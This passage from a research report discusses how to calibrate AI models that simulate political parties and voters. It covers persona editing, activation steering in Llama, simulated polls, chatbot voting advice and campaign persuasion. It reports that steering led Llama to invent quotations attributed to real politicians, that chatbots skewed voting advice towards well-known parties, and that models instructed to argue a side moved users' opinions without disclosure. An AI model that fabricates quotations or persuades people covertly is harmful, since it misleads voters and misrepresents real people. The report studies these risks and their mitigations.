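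These prompts are very easy to try. But κ can fall sharply while the party's average position hardly changes, so a developer should judge the prompts by the outward error on questions with known answers.

### Removing hostile statements from a persona

A persona describes the person a model should play. Researchers often build personas from survey answers, and their choice of answers can create an exaggeration. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) removed political statements from such personas step by step.

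The personas represented respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies. Each included the person's background, ideology, party, vote and main concerns. It also included statements based on the person's ratings from 0 to 100, with "You hate" for ratings of 10 or less and "You love" for ratings of 90 or more. The researchers removed these statements first, then the party membership, then the vote, but kept the ideology throughout.

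Each persona rated both parties from 0 to 100. With the full persona description, the average gap between the two ratings was 15 points wider than in the survey. Removing the love and hate statements from the description brought the gap to the survey value. Removing party membership and the vote as well made it narrower than in the survey. These figures are for GPT-4o mini, and three other models gave consistent results.

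The love and hate statements were based on the same kind of rating that the test asked for, so the full persona contained a blunt version of the answer. The improvement may come mostly from removing those statements. A developer could instead state the rating itself, which would keep the information without describing a rating of 10 as hatred.

Other measures didn't improve at the same step. With the full description, every Democratic persona called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican personas said the same of Democrats. That changed only when the researchers removed party membership from the description. Once all three kinds of statement were gone, 46.0% of Democratic and 22.4% of Republican personas said they would follow someone from the other party on social media. In 2012 Twitter data, 33% of liberal users followed conservatives and 20% of conservative users followed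 liberals.

Michailidis and colleagues also let 500 personas interact on a simulated platform. Those with full descriptions formed almost no ties across party lines. Removing the statements from the public profiles that other personas saw made little difference, but removing them from the private descriptions made a large difference. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" did not reduce the political division, so adding harmless details to a persona is unlikely to help.

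No version of the persona matched every benchmark, so a developer who adjusted the description until it matched one could leave the others badly wrong. The study also measured feelings about parties, not policy positions, so it doesn't show that the same edit would correct a party's position on taxes.

### Giving simulated people stable differences

Developers often try to make simulated party members less uniform by adding randomness or by telling the model that real people hold mixed views. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, these methods weakened Qwen3.8 27B's excessive links between issues mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. The simulated people switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when asked the same question twice, compared with 8.1% for real respondents asked ten days apart.

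The study's alternative is to give each simulated person lasting differences from the party line:

1. The program randomly assigns a level of political interest: high for 25% of people, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
2. It assigns an importance to each of six values, such as tradition and security.
3. It adds differences from the party on named issues, for example that a person's views on taxes are "noticeably more conservative" than those of people with similar politics. People with low interest get many such differences and people with high interest get none.
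4. It sharpens the answers to make each person more consistent. Someone with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three answers would now give the first one about 97% of the time.
5. It adjusts the totals for each party to match published survey results.

With these personas, Qwen's simulated people switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human rate. The researchers then compared methods at 90% of the human level of consistency. The new personas had the smallest error in the correlations between issues for both models on all three surveys. On the survey used to develop the method, the error for Qwen was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second sample of real people. Replacing the political differences with hobbies and daily routines removed the benefit, so longer descriptions alone don't explain it.

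The personas alone don't correct the distance between parties. When the last step used only totals for the whole population, Democrats and Republicans ended up too close together on the two other surveys, at 65% to 83% of the real distance. Ordinary personas had put them too far apart, at 118% to 178%. Preventing the understatement required separate totals for each party.

The method was also less successful on GPT-6.1-Sol, where the sharpening step was unavailable. With party totals, simply asking for mixed views gave a smaller error (1.91) than the method did (2.22). All the surveys were American, and the differences from the party's position were drawn at random, not estimated from how often members of a real party disagree with it. A developer modelling a particular party could replace the random draws with figures from a survey of its members.

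### A partisan direction inside Llama

Developers who have a model's weights can also change its internal activity, a method called steering. As a model reads or writes, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. In this model, a direction is a set of 4,096 weights that turns a hidden state into a single score.

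Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a direction in Llama's hidden states that separates Republican from Democratic text, using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. When asked directly for the author's party, Llama was correct for 64.4% of the tweets. Tam then trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at every layer.

The measure of success was the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. This probability was 0.53 to 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and reached 0.945 at layer 18, where the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. Tam intervened at layer 18 because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained for a change to affect the text.

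If h is the hidden state and w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the two interventions are

weakened: h − (h · w)w

strengthened: h + αw.

The first removes the partisan part of the hidden state. The second pushes the text towards the Republican side if α is positive and towards the Democratic side if α is negative. Tam used pushes of 15% to 30% of the hidden state's length on 150 prompts about contested subjects. The table summarises five of the results.

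| Subject and strength | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All, 15% | Harms patient care and doctors' autonomy | Gives every American fair coverage | "A nightmare for taxpayers", with an invented quotation from a Republican congressman |
| $15 minimum wage, 20% | Helps low-paid workers but may cost jobs | Raises earnings, citing the Economic Policy Institute | Costs families money, citing the libertarian Cato Institute |
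| Repealing Obamacare, 20% | Causes a public health crisis | "Reckless", according to a Democratic senator | Raises costs for sick people, and medical groups oppose it |
| Enlarging the Supreme Court, 20% | A disaster for democracy, with an invented byline | A "grave threat", according to Barack Obama | A power grab by Trump, but constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders, 30% | A plain biography | A champion of the working class | The radical left |

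Weakening the direction made some answers neutral, such as the one about Sanders, but others still leaned left or right. Tam suggests three reasons: the model's general lean may be spread across its weights, partisanship may involve more than one direction, and later layers may restore what the intervention removed. A simpler direction, the difference between the two parties' average hidden states, separated the tweets much less well (0.715), which gives the second reason some support.

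Strengthening the direction reversed some stances, changed the tone of other answers and led the model to attribute invented statements to real people. An invented quotation about Medicare appeared at 15%, the weakest setting tested. For a party model, a false quotation could do more harm than an overstated position.

Pushing the model toward one side didn't always produce that side's policy. Pushing it right still produced an argument against repealing Obamacare, and pushing it left produced an argument against enlarging the Supreme Court, a position more common among Republicans. Tam trained the direction on who wrote each tweet, so it captures a party's subjects, tone and favourite sources as well as its positions. Breaking the direction into smaller features supports this. Of the ten with the most weight, five matched recognisable party themes, such as voting rights for Democrats, while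 another responded to heated language from both sides.

Steering also changed some answers to questions that weren't about politics. When asked where to move in the United States, the model recommended cities such as Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

Tam gives examples of the effects but doesn't score the answers on a political scale. The experiment shows that a push can change a model's political writing, but not how many points a 15% push would move the model on such a scale.

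### Choosing the steering strength

Nobody appears to have set a steering strength by comparing the result with a party's reference position. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used politicians' ideology scores, based on their votes, to choose the steering direction, but not the strength. They asked three models to write as each of 552 US politicians and found the internal activity that best predicted those scores.

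*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports steering at only one fixed strength, applied to a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, the parts of each layer that combine information from different words. This moved the model's Political Compass results towards the chosen side for all 11 wordings of the prompt, but the target was not a real party. Steering of equal strength may also have unequal effects. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) steered Llama and Qwen models along a direction based on politicians' votes and found that simulated voting responded asymmetrically.

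The closest work to calibrated steering concerns demographic groups. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions in roles defined by education, religion and other traits. They computed a vector for each trait by taking the average hidden state for a role and subtracting the average for all the alternatives. Adding these vectors and random noise during a simulation brought the answers closer to those in the World Values Survey and made them more varied. But the program draws new noise for every token, so the same simulated person may answer differently when asked again.

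A developer could choose the steering strength the same way they would choose a training checkpoint, comparing several strengths instead of several stages of training. Someone should also read the output for invented quotations, which a position score won't detect.

| Method | Data needed | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling average positions | Reference positions for several parties on other issues | Scores that are stretched, squeezed or shifted in a regular way | Wrong order, distortions that differ by issue, and the model's prose |
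| Rescaling shares of answers | Survey totals for each party on the same questions | Each party's average and spread on those questions | Wrong links between issues, and the model's prose |
| Supplying documented positions | Questionnaires, votes or manifestos | Missing knowledge of what the party wants | Issues the party hasn't addressed, and strength if the source gives only yes or no |
| Warning about stereotypes | None to apply, a survey to check the effect | Overuse of distinctive answers in some older models | Possibly the average position, which needs a separate check |
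| Removing hostile statements | The survey behind the persona | An exaggerated gap in feelings between parties | Harsh judgements of opponents, and possibly policy positions |
| Adding stable individual differences | A list of issues and survey totals for each party | Overly uniform opinions, without making people inconsistent | Part of the error in links between issues, and the party gap if only overall totals are available |
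| Steering internal activity | The model's weights, labelled texts or voting scores, and reference positions to set the strength | The general lean of the model's writing | Uneven effects across issues, leftover lean and invented quotations |

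## Deciding whether a model is fit for use

A party model that still makes errors after correction may be good enough for one purpose and harmful for another. For example, a researcher who only wants to rank parties can accept a model that exaggerates every distance by the same proportion. The harm also depends on what readers already believe, because the same answer can correct one person's false belief about a party and confirm another's.

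### What people already believe about their opponents

Americans consistently overestimate how much Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes differ, according to *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States*, which draws on more than 30 years of national election surveys. The people who see the most polarisation are also the most likely to vote and to try to change other people's minds. A model that overstates political positions would therefore repeat a mistake that many of its most politically active readers already make.

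People misjudge the other party by a wide margin on questions about basic decency. The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party “the Enemy”?* cites surveys in which 80% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans thought it important to respect people they disagree with. Democrats guessed that only 39% of Republicans would say so, and Republicans guessed 36% for Democrats. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), on every question, participants on average overestimated the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices. People also misjudge the parties' priorities. More in Common's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* describes a 2024 study in which inflation was the top concern of both parties, but many Americans thought Democrats cared most about abortion and transgender policy and Republicans about immigration.

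*The Ties that Blind*, by Parker, Feinberg and colleagues, reports five studies with 4,993 people. Liberals and conservatives mostly agreed with their own side's moderate positions and seldom with its extreme ones. The researchers propose that hostility comes largely from overestimating how many opponents hold the extreme views. In an article about this research, Parker adds that people judge the other side more accurately on many standard policy issues. If they are right, a model that attributes a fringe demand to a typical party member probably does more harm than one that slightly overstates the size of a tax cut.

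People who misjudge their political opponents also tend to be more hostile to them. Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe* reports that at least 70% of each party's supporters overestimated how much the other side disliked and dehumanised them. Overestimating this was associated with avoiding opponents and supporting tactics such as shutting down the other party's news outlets. This is a correlation, and hostility may instead lead people to assume the worst of their opponents.

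*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) gives more direct evidence about models. In one of its surveys, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about environmentally friendly shopping and guessed the other side's answers. Democrats guessed that the average Republican opposed green products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were much more accurate. The bots that spoke for each party were more extreme than the real partisans, but contact with them still reduced hostility. The effect depended mainly on whether the bot was closer to the other party's real views than the person's own guess was.

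Suppose a party stands at −1 on the fuel-tax scale and a model places it at −1.4. Someone who thought the party was at −2 improves their estimate by using the model, but someone who had guessed −1.1 ends up with a worse one. A developer who knows what users believe can therefore require, as a minimum standard, that the model's error be smaller than the users' error.

### Research on parties

For a political scientist, the most harmful error is one that differs between parties, because it can be mistaken for a finding. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* provides an example. It simulated Swiss lawmakers with agents that each drew on a structured record of one politician's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. The agents' ratings of party press releases matched speech-based ratings better for the Social Democrats than for the Greens, and less well for three other parties than for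 either.

| Party | Correlation between agents' ratings and speech-based ratings |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 0.68 |
| Greens | 0.54 |
| FDP | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 0.22 |

Based on the squared correlations, the agents' ratings account for 46% of the variation in the speech-based ratings for the Social Democrats but only 5% for the People's Party. A researcher who used these agents to find out which party is more divided could mistake noise in the People's Party agents for real disagreement. Besides uneven training data, the thesis offers two possible explanations for the gap. Conservative attitudes may be more varied, or right-leaning speakers may describe the world more often than they demand action. The correlations don't show whether the agents were too extreme or too moderate.

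The same experiment shows why a simulation's results shouldn't be checked only against ratings from the simulation itself. The agents of each party worked out a joint statement on each bill and rated how well it represented their views. On 9 of 10 bills, the FDP agents' statements covered more of the party's internal factions than its press releases did, according to those ratings. By ratings based on real speeches, they did so on only 3 of 7. The Centre's result held up, at 9 of 10 bills by the agents' ratings and 6 of 7 by the speech-based ratings, even though its agents' ratings had tracked the speeches poorly.

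A model is fit for comparing parties if it matches records outside its training data about equally well for each of them. The researcher should also repeat the main analysis on real votes or speeches for part of the sample. A result that appears only in the simulated data describes the model rather than the parties.

### Simulated polls

Lost variation in a model's answers does the most damage in polling, because polls report shares of people, and a large sample can hide the problem. A poll of 1,000 real people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With 10,000 simulated people, the calculated margin shrinks to one point, but it accounts only for random sampling error. If the model overestimates support for a policy by eight points, simulating more people shrinks the margin without correcting the estimate.

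The test is to run the model on questions from a recent poll and compare its error for each party with the difference between two real samples. This standard is demanding, since even the best model that Suh and colleagues trained on survey answers was about three times as far from the public as a second sample of people would have been.

Passing this test would only qualify a model to estimate opinion at one moment. Pollsters also want to know how people will react to a debate or a campaign. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether simulated people change their minds as real ones do. It compared them with 526 voters at America in One Room, a 2019 event where participants answered the same questions before and after balanced briefings and discussion. Five models role-played these voters, given each voter's party and 12 other attributes. The table shows the average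 change in answers to five questions about the other party's supporters, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A positive change means more hostility.

| | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the others softened five to seven times as much as people did. GPT-5.1's voters moved in the wrong direction on four of the five questions about the other party, but only 12 of the 47 on policy. All the models gave less varied answers than people did.

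The comparison isn't perfect, since the real voters talked to each other and the simulated ones in the main test only read. But a control condition makes the results hard to defend. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on topics such as pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated voters of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in real voters after the political briefing. A pollster who wants to predict a change in opinion should first check that the model can reproduce a known one and that irrelevant text doesn't change its answers.

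### Voter information

In October 2025, a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. It had given ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked which party to vote for (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. With about 15 parties in parliament and equal numbers of profiles for each, accurate advice would have put these two first roughly 13% of the time.

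The chatbots seem to have picked the best-known party on each side rather than the most extreme. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two parties that forecasters expected to win the most seats. The Socialist Party, which is further left on economics, came first in their recommendations much less often, and the conservative Protestant SGP almost never did. An exception is JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, which the chatbots recommended surprisingly often.

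The cause makes little difference to a voter in the centre. The chatbots hardly ever suggested the Christian Democrats, even to people whose views matched that party's exactly. A moderate conservative could easily have been told to vote for the far right. Confusing a party with its better-known neighbour is therefore the most harmful error in voter information, yet it barely changes the average position error.

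These chatbots were not party models, and they relied largely on their training data. A developer can do better by supplying the parties' own documents. The German service wahl.chat uses manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed a question. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck et al., 2026) tested how well this approach works when the documents are incomplete, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash. The models answered questions about the positions of seven German and eight Dutch parties in the 2025 elections. One version of each prompt included the party's official explanation of its position, based on the questionnaires that voters use. Other versions omitted the explanation, made it vague, or added a contradictory passage from another party. Three other language models judged whether the answers were accurate, impartial and suitably certain.

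With complete information, the models averaged 97% on the German questions, and no party scored below 94%. The average fell to 86% when the explanation was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. Differences between parties also grew. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring party averaged 4.7 percentage points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. In the worst case, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others when the explanation was missing.

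GPT always declined to answer when the explanation was missing. Claude and Qwen usually reported that they had no evidence but often answered from memory. Of those answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position, but the models' training had ended close to the elections. If a party later changes its policy, a model that answers from memory will keep giving the old one.

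The models also toned down the parties' language, which is a form of understatement. This effect varied most between parties, and Die Linke and the far-right AfD stood out. When Peters and colleagues replaced the party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's score on this measure improved more than any other party's. The model had apparently softened the text partly because of the party's name. This finding is less certain than the others, because the judges agreed least about tone and the researchers' preparation had made some passages more forceful than the originals.

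A simple test for a voting guide is to enter each party's own questionnaire answers and check that the guide names that party first. The guide has to pass for small parties as well as large ones, since a good average does not help supporters of a party it never recommends. The developer should then remove one party's documents at a time and check that the guide is equally reliable at declining to answer for each party.

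### Campaign writing

Campaign staff know their own policy and can correct a draft that misstates it, but they have less reason to correct one that exaggerates an opponent's. Because people readily believe the worst of the other side, false claims about opponents are the errors most likely to do harm and least likely to be challenged. The test is to have the model describe rival parties' positions on questions those parties have answered themselves, and to reject it if most of its errors make those positions more extreme than they are.

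Accuracy doesn't settle the matter, though, because a campaign model's purpose is to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues, whose measurements of 43 models showed which ones leaned left or right on each issue, used those results to design an experiment with 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered one proposal on each of four subjects: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each subject, the researchers randomly assigned the participant to one of these conditions:

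- a three-minute chat with a left-leaning or right-leaning model that had instructions to argue for its side
- the same kind of chat with a model that had instructions only to stay on the subject
- a chat with a model that presented both sides
- no chat

Participants then supported or opposed the proposal. Models instructed to argue moved them 10.6 percentage points further towards the model's side than models without such instructions did. Both conservative and liberal arguments were persuasive. Without instructions to argue, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and the confidence interval ruled out the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. The balanced chat had no detectable effect either.

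In a short conversation, a model's own leaning changed people's opinions little, while an instruction to take a side changed them a lot. A party model takes a side by design, so it probably resembles the steered models more than the unsteered ones, even if its positions are perfectly calibrated. The experiment didn't compare moderate arguments with extreme ones, so we don't know whether overstatement makes a model more or less persuasive. It also measured opinions straight after one chat, and the effects may fade, as those of campaign advertisements typically do within days or weeks.

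Participants didn't know the model had been instructed to argue, and they may have been less wary than they would be of an advertisement. Disclosure is therefore part of being fit for campaign use, and it is often missing. The University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026), which covers posts from the Dutch local elections, counted 46 AI-generated items in Lelystad, 37 of them from PVV candidates. The tracker doesn't show whether any of these came from a fine-tuned model, but it suggests that voters can't rely on campaigns to label AI content voluntarily.

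### Better information and better impersonation

Calibration makes a party model more useful to both honest and dishonest users. Readers can recognize a crude model's output by its slogans and by demands that no real member would make. A well-calibrated model could write plausible posts from invented party members, or a believable statement falsely attributed to a politician.

The case for building such models anyway is that they have real benefits. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were especially likely to enjoy using an election chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Zhu still advises people to ask for information about parties rather than a recommendation. An accurate model can also correct false beliefs about political opponents, which a caricature would reinforce. Withholding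 the model may prevent little misuse, because anyone can already prompt a general chatbot to write as a party supporter, and a propagandist may not care whether the result is representative.

However, a propagandist who wants to pass unnoticed among real supporters does care about calibration. The developer of a calibrated model has already done the difficult work of matching the party's tone, range of opinion and typical compromises, and anyone with the weights can remove a label. No study covered here measures whether people find calibrated models harder to detect, so the size of this added risk is unknown.

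The risk is probably greatest for models of named people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* presents a combined model of each party to the public because others could use models of individual politicians to manipulate those politicians. Its agents never vote on their own, and each statement follows the lawmaker's recorded vote. It also asks anyone who deploys such a system to label the output as simulated and keep a link to the evidence behind it. A reasonable compromise is to publish a party model's full test results and offer access through a labelled service, but withhold the weights of any model that imitates an identifiable person.

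European law already covers some of these uses. The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems that influence how people vote, which it classes as high-risk. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet these requirements. Its report gives a start date of 2026 or 2027, depending on negotiations over changes to the act. Peters and colleagues also point to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess risks to elections.

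Enforcement has lagged behind. In early 2026, Dutch media found AI voting guides for the local elections that recommended parties not on the ballot. That March, the interior minister told parliament that no Dutch authority had the power to act against such guides (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026). The founder of one guide, keus.nl, had voluntarily taken it offline. The minister also said that answers remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. That is too sweeping for models that are given a party's clear position, as the 97% in *Polistemics* shows, but it is fair for tools that must find the position themselves.

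### What to report about a party model

Whoever releases a party model should publish enough information for others to judge whether it suits their purpose. The examples below describe an invented model of a party's members of parliament.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Whose positions the model should match, the source, and how far a second source differs | 84 members' questionnaire answers; expert scores differ by 0.2 points on average |
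| Date | When the reference, the training texts and the test date from, and the exact model version | Answers from March 2026, speeches from 2022 to 2025, tested in June 2026 |
| Questions | Full wording, format and number, and which issues were absent from training | 60 questions in two formats, 20 of them on new issues |
| Signed errors | The outward error for each position and issue, with wrong-side answers counted separately | Fuel tax +0.4, immigration −0.1, two answers on the wrong side |
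| Spread | The variation in the model's answers beside the real variation | Standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.9 among members |
| Seeds | The number of training runs and how much the results differ between them | Five runs; fuel-tax error between +0.2 and +0.6 |
| Refusals | The share of unanswered and inconsistent questions, by party and issue | 3% unanswered overall, 11% on immigration |
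| Use | The purpose the tests cover and the purposes they don't | Suitable for comparing parties on tax; untested for advising voters |
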